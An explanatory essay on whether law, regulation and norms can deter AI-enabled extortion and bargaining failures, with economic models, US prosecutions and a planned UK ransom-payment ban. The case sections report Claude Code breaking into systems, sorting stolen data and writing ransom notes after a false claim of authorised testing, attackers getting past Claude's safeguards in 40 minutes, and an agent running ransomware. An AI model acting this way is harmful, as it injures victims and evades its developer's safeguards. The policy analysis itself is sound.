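# Can laws, regulations and norms prevent coercion and failed bargains that involve AI?

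## Threats, failed bargains and what a rule can change

Coercion is the practice of getting people to act by harming them or threatening to. Economists and philosophers have long studied when threats work, and political scientists have asked why parties who could settle a dispute so often fight over it. Artificial intelligence is relevant to both questions. A language model can search a stolen archive for what its owner would most want to hide, write a demand based on it, and do the same to thousands of other owners. People and firms also increasingly hand negotiation to AI agents, which are AI systems that use tools to do things like send messages or make payments with limited supervision. Governments and AI companies have responded with rules that include criminal statutes, bans on ransom payments, duties to remove images, treaties and voluntary agreements. The effect each rule can have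 depends on which part of a threat or negotiation it changes.

### Threats, offers and hard bargaining

A threat is a statement that the speaker (the threatener) will harm someone (the target) unless the target does what the speaker demands, as when a boy tells a classmate that he will hit him unless he hands over his homework. An offer proposes to make the other person better off in return for something, as when a neighbour promises someone 20 pounds to mow the lawn. If the classmate hands over the homework out of fear, the boy has coerced him. People can also coerce without words, by harming the target until the target gives in, as when a landlord cuts off the heating until a tenant moves out. Extortion is coercion to obtain money or another benefit, as when a gang makes a shopkeeper pay every week by threatening to break his windows. It is a crime, though its legal definition differs by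 country. Leverage is whatever the threatener can use to harm the target, such as stolen files, a locked computer system or a damaging image.

A threat is a proposal to make someone worse off relative to some point of comparison. Kiener, in *Coercion*, an entry for the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy, traces the modern debate to Robert Nozick, who in 1969 named this point of comparison the baseline. It can be statistical (what would normally happen) or moral (what ought to happen). The two usually agree, but they give different answers in Nozick's case of a slave owner who beats his slave every morning and says he will not do so tomorrow if the slave performs some task. This is an offer under the statistical baseline but a threat under the moral one. Nozick's solution was to use the baseline that the recipient prefers, so the slave faces a threat.

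A party that bargains hard uses its freedom to refuse a deal. The ethics handout *Coercion* (2026) retells an example from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's objection to Nozick, in which a merchant raises his prices. His customers are worse off than they were last week, but he is only making them a poorer offer. A customer who walks out keeps her money and is as well off as she would be if the shop did not exist. By the same reasoning, a purchasing agent is bargaining hard if it writes to a supplier, "lower the price or we buy elsewhere", but it is making a threat if it writes, "lower the price or we publish your customer list".

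This test is hard to apply in some cases. A blackmailer may threaten to do something lawful, such as telling the truth about an affair. Kiener describes one explanation of why this is wrong, which is that the blackmailer improperly ties an act that may be legitimate on its own to a demand. Shavell (1993), in *An Economic Analysis of Threats and Their Illegality*, gives a reason based on consequences, which is that punishing blackmail lets people act freely without fear of having to pay to keep lawful but embarrassing facts secret. Philosophers also disagree about whether coercion is wrongful by definition. A police officer who shouts "drop the gun or I will shoot" coerces lawfully under the broad definition above. The rules at issue here target wrongful threats, so someone has to distinguish those from legitimate pressure, and with an AI negotiator they have to do so before the conversation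 starts.

Payoffs alone do not distinguish extortion from trade. Baumann, in *Factors of extortion scenarios*, imagines that Alice and Bob each own $10,000 and that Alice has a button that destroys all of Bob's money at a cost of $500 to herself. She demands $1,000 for not pressing it. If Bob pays, both end up better off than if she presses it, just as a buyer and a seller both gain from a sale. But giving in to extortion encourages others to threaten the same target, so paying Alice may end up costing Bob far more than $1,000, whereas a successful trade leads to more trade. People who expect threats also spend effort in advance on becoming poor targets, while those who expect trade spend it on making deals easier. Baumann thinks extortion has a bad reputation because its existence leaves the average person worse off. He admits that the line between extortion and trade depends on a vague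 idea of what each party would have done "by default".

### Why bargains fail

A bargaining failure is an outcome that leaves every party worse off than an agreement they could have reached. For example, two siblings inherit a house worth 300,000, fight over it for two years, pay lawyers a total of 40,000, and are each awarded half by the court. Each ends up with 130,000, but would have had 150,000 if they had agreed to an equal split at the start. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) uses "conflict" in a similarly wide sense, which includes lawsuits, wars, overfishing and any other outcome between parties with partly opposed interests that could be made better for one party without being made worse for another.

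War is the standard example of a failed bargain in the literature. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist explanations for war*, pointed out that fighting always destroys something, so there should nearly always be a settlement that both sides prefer. Suppose, with invented numbers, that two countries dispute a territory worth 100 to each, that country A would win a war with a probability of 60%, and that war would cost each side 20. A can expect 60 − 20 = 40 from fighting and B can expect 40 − 20 = 20, so both would do better than war under any division that gives A between 40 and 80. On this view, an explanation of war must show why the two governments missed every deal in that range, not just that a side expected to gain from fighting.

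Fearon found two convincing explanations. One is that leaders have private information and a motive to misrepresent it. They know more about their own strength and resolve than their opponents do, and they gain by exaggerating both, so their opponents cannot take their word. The same can happen in the sale of a used car. Suppose the seller would take 6,000 and the buyer would pay 7,000, but the buyer swears that 5,500 is his limit. The seller assumes that he is bluffing or can't afford more, and they part without a deal that both wanted. Fearon noted a parallel with research on lawsuits, which attributes costly trials to each party's private knowledge of the strength of its case.

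His other explanation is the inability to commit. Both sides may see a good agreement and still refuse it because one of them would later have a reason to break it. A declining power might accept concessions from a rising one, but no court can enforce promises between states, so it has no assurance that the rising power will still honour them in ten years.

Fearon also considered whether bargains fail because the stakes, such as a throne, cannot be divided. He found this explanation less persuasive, because the parties can usually add side payments, link the dispute to other issues or take turns. Clifton (2020), in *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence*, describes a variation by the political scientist Robert Powell in which two countries that trust the same war simulator could let a simulated war allocate the whole territory instead of fighting a real one. The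 losing side would still have to accept the result, so the countries would still face the commitment problem.

Bargains can also fail because the parties make incompatible demands about what is fair, even when nobody hides anything. For example, two siblings may inherit a house. One thinks an equal split is obviously fair, while the other, who nursed their mother for six years, thinks a two-thirds share is fair. Both positions are coherent, but if both siblings announce that they will not compromise, the dispute goes to court. Hammond and colleagues describe this as a problem of too many reasonable solutions: a resource can be split in many ways, and conflict may follow when the parties' demands add up to more than there is. Economists have proposed several general principles for choosing one split, but these do not settle the matter if two AI systems follow different ones.

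Threats are relevant here because carrying one out is a bargaining failure. Clifton observes that it harms the target and also leaves the threatener directly worse off, sometimes with the added risk of retaliation or prosecution. If the target pays, much less is destroyed at the time, but the payment finances and encourages the next attempt. A rule that persuades targets to refuse can therefore increase the number of threats carried out at first, even if it reduces the number made later.

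### Commitment helps cooperation and threats alike

A credible commitment is a promise or threat that others believe because the speaker could not easily back out of it. Much of ordinary commerce depends on such commitments, as when a builder starts work because a contract binds the owner to pay. Hammond and colleagues expect AI systems to make new kinds of commitment possible. A system could, for instance, verifiably erase confidential information from its memory after using it, which no human adviser can do. They call this power "dual-use" because whatever makes promises believable can also make threats believable.

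Paying is worthwhile for the target only if it lowers the expected harm by more than the amount demanded. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that publication of a company's files would cost it 500,000, and that the threatener will publish them with a probability of 80% if the company refuses and 10% if it pays. Payment then lowers the probability by 70 percentage points, which is worth 350,000, so a demand for 200,000 succeeds. If the company instead believes that the probability of publication after payment is 60%, paying lowers its expected loss by only 100,000, and it should refuse. An extortionist must therefore convince the target both that it will do harm if the target refuses and that it will hold back if the target pays. This is why, in an example from Hammond and colleagues, ransomware (software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays) works better when the attacker can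 credibly promise to restore the data.

*Threats Without Binding Commitment* (Shavell and Spier, 2002) analyses a threatener who cannot commit to carrying out a threat if the target refuses to pay, or to holding back if the target pays. If carrying out the threat would benefit the threatener, success depends on whether the threatener can repeat it after a payment. If carrying it out would leave the threatener worse off, the threat extracts no money, because a rational target knows that the threatener would not follow through. Real extortionists get around this second result by finding ways to commit themselves. The teaching notes *Credibility*, which draw on a textbook by Avinash Dixit and Barry Nalebuff, list reputation, contracts, cutting off communication, burning one's bridges and negotiating through an agent with a fixed mandate.

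Courts enforce contracts of sale, but Clifton notes that the law typically gives a threatener no way to ask publicly for imprisonment if he fails to carry out his threat. Software can make a threat binding without a court's approval. For example, a program that its owner cannot stop could publish a victim's files at midnight unless payment arrives. Hammond and colleagues warn that such commitments may be credible only to the extent that no human can intervene. This gives people a reason to remove human control, and a mistaken threat would then be carried out too. Hammond and colleagues wrote in 2025 that agents with commitment powers were not yet widespread, so this part of the argument rests more on theory than on cases.

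Targets can commit too. A firm may announce that it never pays, so that it would lose credibility if it gave in. Baumann concludes that nobody yet knows whether better means of commitment favour threateners or targets when both have them. The danger of a race to commit first does seem clear. In the game of Chicken, two drivers head for each other, and each gains by being the first to throw out the steering wheel, because the other must then swerve. If both throw out their wheels at the same moment, neither can swerve and they crash.

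### What a threat is worth to the threatener

A simple model connects these ideas to rules. It treats the threatener as someone who compares expected gains with expected costs, as economists usually do when they analyse crime:

expected profit = (chance of payment × demand) − cost of the attempt − (chance of punishment × penalty)

In an invented example, someone making a threat demands 200,000, has a 25% chance of being paid and faces an expected penalty of 20,000. The expected income is 50,000. If each attempt costs 20,000 in labour and equipment, the expected profit is 10,000. If AI reduces the cost of an attempt to 2,000 and nothing else changes, the expected profit rises to 28,000.

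| Invented example | Attempt costs 20,000 | Attempt costs 2,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Expected profit per attempt | 10,000 | 28,000 |
| Payment rate at which threats stop paying | 20% | 11% |
| Smallest demand worth making, at a 25% payment rate | 160,000 | 88,000 |
| Expected profit if the payment rate falls to 15% | −10,000 | 8,000 |

Threats break even at a payment rate equal to the sum of the two costs divided by the demand, which is 20% before (40,000 / 200,000) and 11% after (22,000 / 200,000). The bottom row matters most for policy because a rule that lowered the payment rate from 25% to 15% would have made the old threat unprofitable but leaves the cheaper one profitable. A threatener with 200,000 to spend can also afford 100 attempts at the new cost, up from 10 at the old one. If targets pay as often as before, the expected total profit rises from 100,000 to 2.8 million.

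Published estimates suggest that a fall in cost of this kind is realistic for some steps. Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits*, use a similar formula, in which the value of an attack is the profit per victim times the number of victims, minus the cost of finding a weakness and building the attack. They argue that attackers used to choose between putting much effort into one rich target and using the same crude attack on millions, because tailoring an attack took human labour. They had language models read half a million emails from about 150 employees of the energy company Enron. Without human help, a model found an executive's affair, which a blackmailer could use. At early 2025 prices, reading the emails cost roughly $60 to $100, compared with $1.50 for an older scanning tool. Even the higher figure is less than a dollar per employee. If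 a tenth of the attempts fail because the model made something up, the attacker loses only about a tenth of the value. *Ransomware 3.0* (2025) estimates that its prototype costs about $0.70 to run for a complete attack. Neither figure includes everything that a criminal pays for, such as laundering the proceeds, and both come from researchers' own experiments.

AI may change the other terms as well. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, modelled nine kinds of cyberattack to estimate how AI affects the number of attackers, the number of attempts, the chance of success and the damage. In seven of the nine models, risk was higher with the AI of the time than without it, and no single factor accounted for most of the increase. These estimates are uncertain. Nine human experts estimated the effects for one scenario, but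 the project relied on language models simulating experts to produce estimates at scale. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions.

The profit model omits several factors. A larger demand is usually less likely to be paid. A government or a vengeful former partner may want something other than money and keep making threats at a loss. The expected penalty per threat may also shrink as the number of threats grows, because a person who makes a hundred threats cannot serve a hundred full sentences.

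### Whom a rule binds

Each instrument places a duty on somebody, and the choice of that party largely determines which term of the model moves.

| Who must obey | Example | Main effect |
|---|---|---|
| The threatener | A criminal law against extortion | Raises the expected penalty |
| The target | A ban on paying ransoms | Lowers the chance of payment |
| The holder of the leverage | A website's duty to take down a fabricated image | Weakens the harm, and so lowers the chance of payment |
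| The AI's developer or operator | A duty to test for misuse, or liability for what an agent does | Raises the cost of an attempt |
| The AI system itself | A built-in refusal to break the law | Raises the cost of an attempt, or prevents it |

Punishing the threatener works like a counterthreat. In Baumann's example, if Bob also has a button that destroys $2,000 of Alice's money and $1,000 of his own, and he is certain to press it if she presses hers, carrying out her threat costs her $2,500 instead of $500. Bob then loses $11,000, so the ratio of his loss to hers drops from 20 to 4.4. Baumann suggests that legal prosecution, which does this for everyone, may be one of the main reasons extortion is fairly rare.

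Rules can also deter the target from paying. The company that would pay up to 350,000 for relief will refuse a demand of 200,000 once the expected fine for paying exceeds 150,000. The obvious objection is that the state then punishes a victim, who also faces an 80% chance of seeing the files published.

Rules can place duties on developers, the companies that build AI models, and on operators, the people or firms that set agents running. These duties reach people who have an address and assets, which many extortionists lack in practice. Designers can also build duties into the AI itself. A law-following AI is an agent designed to refuse illegal actions even when its user orders them. A surrogate goal protects the target of a threat. It is a harmless extra goal that a designer gives an agent so that anyone making a threat targets that goal instead of what the user values.

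When a bargain fails without a threat, the profit model does not apply, and a rule has to remove a cause of the failure. Enforceable contracts let the parties commit to a deal. Duties to disclose and rights to inspect reduce private information. A default rule, such as equal shares for siblings when there is no will, gives the parties one split to expect.

### Who enforces laws, regulations and norms

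Laws are binding rules made by a legislature or the courts. Police and prosecutors enforce criminal law, but in civil matters the injured party has to sue. Regulations are more detailed binding rules that a public body issues under a power granted by law. The same body usually enforces them by inspecting, fining and withdrawing licences. Norms are shared expectations that members of a group, rather than officials, enforce by refusing to deal with offenders or by thinking less of them.

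A document's label can mislead readers about how it is enforced. A treaty is law, but Fearon notes that no agency can credibly threaten reprisal against a state that uses force. Compliance therefore depends heavily on what other states do, much as it does with a norm. Voluntary pledges by AI companies also depend heavily on what others do, unless a contract or statute gives someone the right to enforce them.

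One weakness of norms against giving in to extortion is that everyone benefits if threats stop working, but each target would rather someone else made the sacrifice of refusing. Baumann calls this a public goods problem and cites the G8 commitment not to pay ransoms for hostages, which he says only the United States and Britain kept. Reputation also works only if people can recognise an offender the next time. Hammond and colleagues propose unique identifiers for AI agents because otherwise an operator whose agent has misbehaved can delete it and start another.

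### Detection, attribution, jurisdiction and displacement

Three obstacles reduce the chance of punishment, and their effects multiply. First, someone must detect the offence, which is difficult when the target pays to keep a secret. Second, someone must establish which person or organisation is responsible. AI agents make this attribution harder because people can deploy them remotely and create or destroy them easily. Third, a court or authority must have jurisdiction, or legal power, over the suspect, which it may lack if the suspect is in a country that does not extradite.

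Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the authorities learn of half of all threats, identify the culprit in a fifth of those and can reach a fifth of the culprits they identify. The chance of punishment is then 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 2%. With a penalty equivalent to 1,000,000, this gives the expected penalty of 20,000 in the earlier example. A 3% chance of punishment would have brought the profit to zero at the old cost of an attempt, but at the new cost it takes 4.8%. In this calculation, raising the penalty has the same effect as raising the chance of punishment, but offenders who like risk respond more to the likelihood of conviction than to the severity of the sentence.

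Displacement is the shift of a harmful activity to targets, places or methods that a rule does not cover. It can defeat a rule even when everyone the rule covers obeys it. Threateners look for whoever seems most likely to give in, so a payment ban for hospitals and ministries may send them to dentists and small manufacturers. In the table of invented figures, cheaper attempts make smaller targets worthwhile by lowering the smallest demand worth making from 160,000 to 88,000. *Ransomware 3.0* likewise predicts that automation will let real extortionists profit from smaller victims they once ignored. Extortionists can also change methods. If the large AI companies make their models refuse such work, an extortionist can turn to an open-weight model, whose files anyone may download and run with no company between the user and the system.

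## AI-run data extortion and the criminal law

Data extortion is the theft of files followed by a threat to publish or sell them unless their owner pays. Criminals did this before language models existed, and the laws against it apply whether or not the criminal uses AI. These laws are difficult to enforce because AI lets one person attack more victims in less time, while police still need months or years to identify a suspect and bring them to court.

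### The August 2025 case

Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) describes one such crime in detail. The offender used Claude Code, a version of Anthropic's AI model Claude that writes and runs programs for the user. In about a month, the attacks may have affected at least 17 organisations, including government bodies, healthcare providers, emergency services and religious institutions. The offender copied the victims' files and threatened to publish them, rather than locking their computers.

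Claude searched for vulnerable systems, helped the offender break into them, and extracted and sorted data, including medical records and bank details. It also studied the victims' finances to decide how much to demand, and wrote ransom notes that included each victim's financial figures and threats of trouble with regulators. The demands were usually between $75,000 and $500,000 in Bitcoin, but occasionally higher. Victims had 48 to 72 hours to pay.

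An extortionist wants to demand as much as the victim will pay but no more, because a victim who is asked for too much pays nothing. Victims normally keep their limit secret, but a model that has read their financial records can estimate it. A sample note that Anthropic reconstructed states the demand as a fraction of what publishing the stolen files would cost the victim. In the note, the extortionist also lists who will receive the files if the victim refuses, and promises to delete them if the victim pays.

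People used to do this work for a share of the ransom. Deniss Zolotarjovs negotiated for Karakurt, a Russia-based extortion group, and typically kept about 10% of each payment, according to WCPO's *FBI Cincinnati secures federal prison sentence for man behind Russian ransomware group*. Prosecutors said that he searched the stolen databases of a company that handled children's medical records. When the company refused to pay, he emailed thousands of patients and investors, warning that their data would go on sale. On a $500,000 ransom, his commission would be $50,000, and an offender whose AI model can do the same job keeps most of that money.

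Anthropic did not report whether any of the 17 organisations paid, and it did not name a suspect.

### Cases from 2026

The extortion cases in Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) involve larger thefts. Suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a collective known for stealing data and demanding payment to keep it private, took more than a terabyte from a technology provider, including millions of payment card records. They posted the data on a public website to press the company to pay. Another suspected affiliate broke into a software provider and took data belonging to about 200 of its customers, with AI agents doing nearly all of the work. A Russian-speaking offender outside this group stole about 26 gigabytes from one victim and tried to get between $1.5 million and $2.5 million for it, through extortion or a sale.

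Anthropic cautions that it chose these cases because they were notable, so they are weak evidence of how common such attacks are. It found that people still chose the targets and decided how to make money from the results. AI mainly reduced the skill and labour each attack required, while the potential gains stayed much the same. This matches the earlier invented example of cheaper attempts.

*JADEPUFFER* (Clark, 2026) describes what Clark's employer, the security firm Sysdig, considers the first complete extortion operation run by a language model. An AI agent encrypted 1,342 configuration records in an organisation's database and left a ransom note. When one login failed, the agent had a working fix 31 seconds later. Clark clarified in ITPro's *'It’s a marker of where extortion tradecraft is heading'* that a person had chosen the victim, set up the infrastructure and found the initial credentials.

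The operation failed as extortion because the agent never saved the key needed to unlock the records. The victim could not have recovered them by paying. The Bitcoin address in the note matches an example in technical documentation, so the model may have made it up. If many AI-run attacks leave data unrecoverable, victims will have less reason to pay, but they will still lose their data.

### Which crimes apply

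A data extortionist usually commits several crimes in a row. Breaking into a computer is computer misuse, demanding money under threat is extortion, and hiding where the ransom came from is money laundering. Prosecutors can charge whichever of these they can prove.

Recent guilty pleas in the United States show the range:

- **Extortion.** Ryan Goldberg and Kevin Martin, two cybersecurity professionals who attacked companies with ransomware, pleaded guilty in December 2025 to conspiring to interfere with commerce by extortion, according to Help Net Security's *Two cybersecurity pros get prison time for helping ransomware gang* (2026).
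- **Computer misuse.** Aleksei Volkov broke into networks and sold the access to gangs that made the threats. His plea covered computer fraud conspiracy, identity theft and money laundering, as described in Help Net Security's *Russian initial access broker helped ransomware gangs extort millions* (2026).
- **Money laundering and fraud.** Zolotarjovs, who did make threats, admitted conspiring to launder money and to commit wire fraud, which is fraud by electronic communication.

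These laws still apply when a person uses AI to make a threat they intend, because the crimes depend on what the person does and intends. A kidnapper who lets a computer choose the ransom figure has still demanded a ransom. Similarly, someone who tells an AI agent to steal a company's files and make the company pay for their return has intended both the theft and the threat, even if the agent chose the wording and the price. Sysdig's case fits this description. Juraj Janosik of the security company ESET said in Hindustan Times' *World’s first agentic AI ransomware attack, and an unchartered territory* that there was no evidence that the agent had chosen its target or started the operation on its own. Intent would be harder to prove if the user had only told an agent to "make money from these files", and the crime of extortion may not apply if nobody intended a threat.

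Prosecutors may be unable to charge conspiracy when an offender replaces a gang with an AI agent, because a conspiracy is an agreement between at least two people. Several of the pleas above were to conspiracy. Prosecutors can still charge the break-in and the threat, but they also lose the accomplices who might have testified. The AI company's records of what the offender asked for may partly make up for the lost testimony.

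### The executive order of June 2026

Section 4 of President Trump's 2 June 2026 executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, directs the Attorney General to prioritise cases against anyone who uses AI to break into or damage a computer, or who uses AI during such a break-in to further another crime. It lists the federal statutes on identity fraud, computer fraud and wire fraud, and adds "all other applicable Federal criminal laws". It does not list the general extortion statute, but the computer fraud statute also covers extortion by threatening to damage a computer or reveal stolen data.

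The order creates no new crimes, as the law firm Linklaters notes in *New U.S. AI executive order favors tech innovation while prioritizing security*. It changes which cases federal prosecutors should take first, but it provides no money. The priority applies only to cases that involve illegal access to a computer. If an employee overhears that a colleague is having an affair and asks a chatbot to write a blackmail letter about it, ordinary extortion law applies but the priority does not.

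Prosecutors can act on this priority only when they have identified the offender and can reach that person. Section 2 may do more against offenders abroad, because repairing software makes attacks harder wherever the attacker lives. It directs the Treasury and other agencies to form a clearinghouse with AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure to find weaknesses in software and coordinate repairs. Companies take part voluntarily.

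### Identifying and reaching offenders

Anthropic says that investigators can no longer rely on the sophistication of an attack as a clue to who was behind it, because one person with AI can now run operations that once required a skilled team. Some offenders also conceal their identity by using other people's AI accounts. The ShinyHunters affiliates stole an access key from one victim and used it for about three weeks to attack other organisations, so the activity appeared to come from the key's rightful owner.

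AI can also leave evidence. The agent in Sysdig's case added comments to its code explaining why it took each step, which human attackers rarely do. Some offenders are still careless. For example, one suspected ShinyHunters affiliate exposed the address of his own server.

Once investigators have identified a suspect, arrest or extradition often depends on where the suspect is. Police in Spain arrested Artem Stryzhak, a Ukrainian who used the Nefilim and Hive ransomware, in June 2024, and the United States had him in custody by April 2025. His alleged accomplice Volodymyr Tymoshchuk is still free, despite an American reward of up to $11 million (Help Net Security, *Ukrainian ransomware hacker sentenced, $11 million reward offered for co-conspirator*, 2026). Police caught Volkov in Italy, and Ukraine extradited Karen Vardanyan, a member of the Ryuk ransomware gang (Greig, *Ryuk ransomware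 operator gets 2-year sentence after extorting victims for $1.2 million*, 2026). Offenders who stay in Russia are much safer. Prosecutors said Karakurt's members used corruption and government connections to avoid arrest there.

Extradition can take years even from a country that cooperates. Police in Cyprus arrested Searzhudin Aktulaev in May 2021 over an alleged data-theft campaign in 2016 and 2017, but he did not reach the United States until August 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Russian hacker faces up to 20 years in prison* (2026). He has not been convicted. By comparison, some of the AI-assisted intrusions Anthropic describes took two to three hours, and one offender attacked about thirty AI companies in roughly four days.

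Delay weakens deterrence because people care less about distant penalties. In the earlier invented example, the expected penalty was 20,000 per attempt. If the penalty comes five years later and the threatener discounts the future at 20% a year, it counts for about 8,000. If each attempt costs 2,000, the expected profit per attempt rises from 28,000 to about 40,000.

### What arrests, takedowns and sanctions have achieved

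American courts have imposed substantial sentences on the offenders they could reach. Cameron Wagenius, a former soldier, was sentenced for conspiring to hack telecommunications companies and threaten to release their data (U.S. Department of Justice, *Former U.S. Soldier Sentenced for Hacking and Extortion Scheme*, 2026). Angelo Martino, who worked with Goldberg and Martin, received 70 months in prison for aiding BlackCat ransomware attacks (The Hacker News, *Ransomware Negotiator Gets 70 Months in Prison for Aiding BlackCat Attacks*, 2026).

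| Offender | Role | Prison sentence | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zolotarjovs | Negotiated for Karakurt | 8 years 6 months | WCPO |
| Volkov | Sold access to networks | 6 years 9 months | Help Net Security |
| Stryzhak | Attacked companies with Nefilim and Hive | 5 years 10 months | Help Net Security |
| Wagenius | Threatened to release telecom data | 5 years 10 months | U.S. Department of Justice |
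| Martino | Betrayed clients and joined BlackCat attacks | 5 years 10 months | The Hacker News |
| Goldberg and Martin | Attacked companies with BlackCat | 4 years each | Help Net Security |
| Vardanyan | Member of Ryuk | 2 years | Greig |

Punishment does not rise in proportion to the number of victims. Vardanyan received the shortest sentence, although prosecutors attributed more than 2,400 attacks and at least $15 million in ransoms to him and his co-conspirators. The offenders had different roles, so their sentences are hard to compare. But a single case can cover many threats, and a Canadian man recently pleaded guilty over a scheme that hit more than 165 organisations, according to Law360's *Canadian Man Cops To Extensive Hacking, Extortion Scheme*.

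Goldberg, Martin and Martino worked in the industry that helps companies respond to cyberattacks. In 2023 they used BlackCat, a ransomware service whose administrators took 20% of each ransom, to extort about $1.2 million in Bitcoin from one victim. Goldberg later tried to flee, and the FBI tracked him through ten countries. Martino also negotiated with BlackCat on behalf of five victims while secretly telling the gang their insurance limits and bargaining positions, so the gang could demand as much as each victim could pay. In the 2025 case, Claude used the victims' stolen financial records to estimate how much to demand, without an insider's help.

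Officials said Martino helped take more than $75 million from victims (Holt, 2026, *A ransomware negotiator who colluded with attackers to scam victims was sentenced*). By July 2026 the authorities had seized $10 million of his assets, at most about 13% of that sum.

Police can also help victims directly by breaking into a gang's systems or building tools that unlock files. The FBI did this against BlackCat in December 2023. Officials estimate that its decryption tool saved victims $99 million in ransom payments, though this figure depends on how many victims would otherwise have paid. The FBI also gave a decryption key to one of the victims that Stryzhak attacked with Hive, and that victim recovered its data without paying.

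Decryption tools don't help against a threat to publish stolen data, because the victim still has its files and fears that others will see them. The offender in the August 2025 case used only this kind of threat, as did the ShinyHunters affiliates. Police might seize a server that holds the data, but they can't be sure that the offender has no other copy.

Sanctions have had limited effect on people whom Russia protects. In 2025 the US Treasury sanctioned three Russians over Media Land, a St Petersburg company that rents internet infrastructure to hackers. In July 2026 prosecutors indicted them, alleging that the network had helped cause $62 million in damage (Lyngaas, 2026, *US indicts Russians alleged to be at center of major cybercrime network*). Brett Leatherman, head of the FBI's cyber division, said they were "likely still shielding criminal activity". He added that the FBI was watching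 whether criminals would move to other hosting companies, a form of displacement.

None of these figures measures how many attacks enforcement prevents. The FBI tracked more than 70 ransomware attacks in southern Ohio in 2025, 50% more than the year before. The number might have been higher without the arrests, but the arrests have not been enough to reduce attacks there.

### Enforcement by AI companies

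AI companies can act against an offender without knowing the person's name or asking another country for help. After the August 2025 case, Anthropic banned the accounts, began building a detector for similar activity and shared technical clues with partners. The company says it also shares intelligence with authorities where it considers this appropriate. A ban makes an attempt slightly harder, since the offender has to find another account or model.

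Bans often come late, and in the 2025 case at least 17 organisations may have been affected by then. Refusing early is difficult because legitimate security testers ask for much of the same help, and the offender had told Claude that the attacks were authorised tests.

Los Angeles Times' *Hacker used Anthropic’s Claude AI to steal Mexican government data* (2026) reported a claim by the security firm Gambit Security that an unidentified user of Claude stole 150 gigabytes of data from Mexican government agencies. Several of the named agencies said they had found no breach, and there were no reports of an extortion demand. Claude refused some requests, but Gambit's researchers found the attackers needed only 40 minutes to get around its safeguards, according to Live Science's *Hackers used AI to steal hundreds of millions of Mexican government* (2026). The attackers also used an OpenAI model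 to make sense of the stolen documents. Anthropic banned the accounts involved, but a ban by one company does not stop an offender from using another company's model.

Stolen access keys weaken bans further. If Anthropic blocks a stolen key, the owner loses service and the thief can switch to another. In 2026 a political hacker ran a month-long campaign entirely on stolen keys. Offenders have also used publicly available software to coordinate AI agents during attacks instead of building their own.

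Offenders can also avoid bans by running open-weight models. How much this matters depends on how capable those models are. Anthropic found no malicious cyber activity on its most capable models, Fable and Mythos, and says that their safeguards greatly limit harmful uses. The offenders in its 2026 cyber cases used its less powerful models. An extortionist could therefore do the same work without risking a ban if an open-weight model matched those less powerful models.

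## Banning ransom payments: the British plan and earlier bans

A payment ban makes it illegal for the target of a ransom demand to pay. Regulators can easily find a hospital or a power company, whereas police rarely reach extortionists who stay in Russia. If enough targets refuse to pay, ransom demands stop being profitable wherever the attacker lives. The British government announced a ban on 3 December 2026 and called it the first of its kind, although North Carolina and Florida already forbid their public bodies from paying.

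### The plan of December 2026

The ban would apply to the whole public sector, including hospitals, schools and councils, and to providers of critical national infrastructure, such as power stations and transport hubs, according to the Cabinet Office's *Government to make UK hardest place in the world to conduct ransomware* (2026). Other companies could still pay. The journalist Alexander Martin explains in *UK moves forward on ransomware ban, waters down reporting requirements* (2026) that medium and large organisations would have to report a ransomware attack within 72 hours of discovering it and again after 28 days. Any that paid a ransom would have to tell the authorities afterwards. Smaller businesses could report voluntarily, as more than 300 did in the past year.

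The ban would also cover extortion that relies only on stolen data, and organisations that broke it would face penalties including fines, according to a BBC report cited in Help Net Security's *UK to ban ransomware payments for public sector, critical infrastructure orgs*. A ban only on payments to unlock systems would not have covered attacks like those of August 2025, which relied only on stolen files.

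The plan has no legal force yet. The government intends to include it in the forthcoming National Security Bill, but it gave no timetable and did not explain how it would enforce the ban, as Infosecurity Magazine noted. More detail should come in the National Cyber Action Plan, a strategy for defending the wider economy against hackers. Officials first meant to publish that strategy by the end of 2025, but after several delays they were aiming for 9 December 2026 (Martin, 2026, *UK's long-awaited National Cyber Action Plan delayed again*).

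### What changed after the consultation

The ban began as one of three proposals that the Home Office consulted on from January to April 2025. According to the Home Office's *Government response to ransomware legislative proposals* (2025), 72% of survey respondents supported the targeted ban and 23% opposed it. Among respondents from the public sector and critical infrastructure, 82% supported it. The 233 people and organisations in the survey chose to respond, so these figures are a poor guide to wider opinion.

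| Proposal of January 2025 | Support in the consultation | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on payments by public bodies and critical infrastructure | 72% | Goes ahead |
| Duty on other victims to notify officials before paying | 47% for a version covering everyone | Missing from the announcement |
| Duty to report attacks | 63% for a version covering everyone | Only medium and large organisations |

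Under the missing proposal, which the government called a payment prevention regime, a victim outside the ban would have told officials that it intended to pay. Officials would have offered advice and checked who might receive the money. They could have blocked a payment that risked breaking sanctions or terrorist finance law, but otherwise the victim would have decided whether to pay. The idea was much more popular with individuals (64%) than with organisations (36%). Some respondents worried about how long officials would take to decide while a company's systems were down.

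A report made after payment still gives police information, but it comes too late for officials to stop the payment or offer an alternative. The FBI, for example, gave one victim of the Hive gang a key that unlocked its data. A company that pays quietly on the first day would not find out about such a key.

### Why a victim might still pay

A ban can deter future attacks only if attackers believe that the organisations it covers will refuse to pay. An organisation already under attack has different incentives, because refusing will not undo the attack. In an invented example, ransomware locks a hospital's records. Recovering without the attacker's help would cost £3 million, and the attacker demands £500,000. If paying restores everything, the hospital saves £2.5 million by paying. A penalty changes its decision only if the expected penalty exceeds £2.5 million. If the authorities would discover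 one secret payment in four, the fine would have to exceed £10 million.

Paying is less attractive if the attacker may not restore the data. The table assumes that payment either restores everything or achieves nothing.

| Chance that payment works | Expected saving from paying | Fine needed if every payment comes to light | Fine needed if one in four comes to light |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | £2.5 million | £2.5 million | £10 million |
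| 60% | £1.3 million | £1.3 million | £5.2 million |
| 20% | £0.1 million | £0.1 million | £0.4 million |

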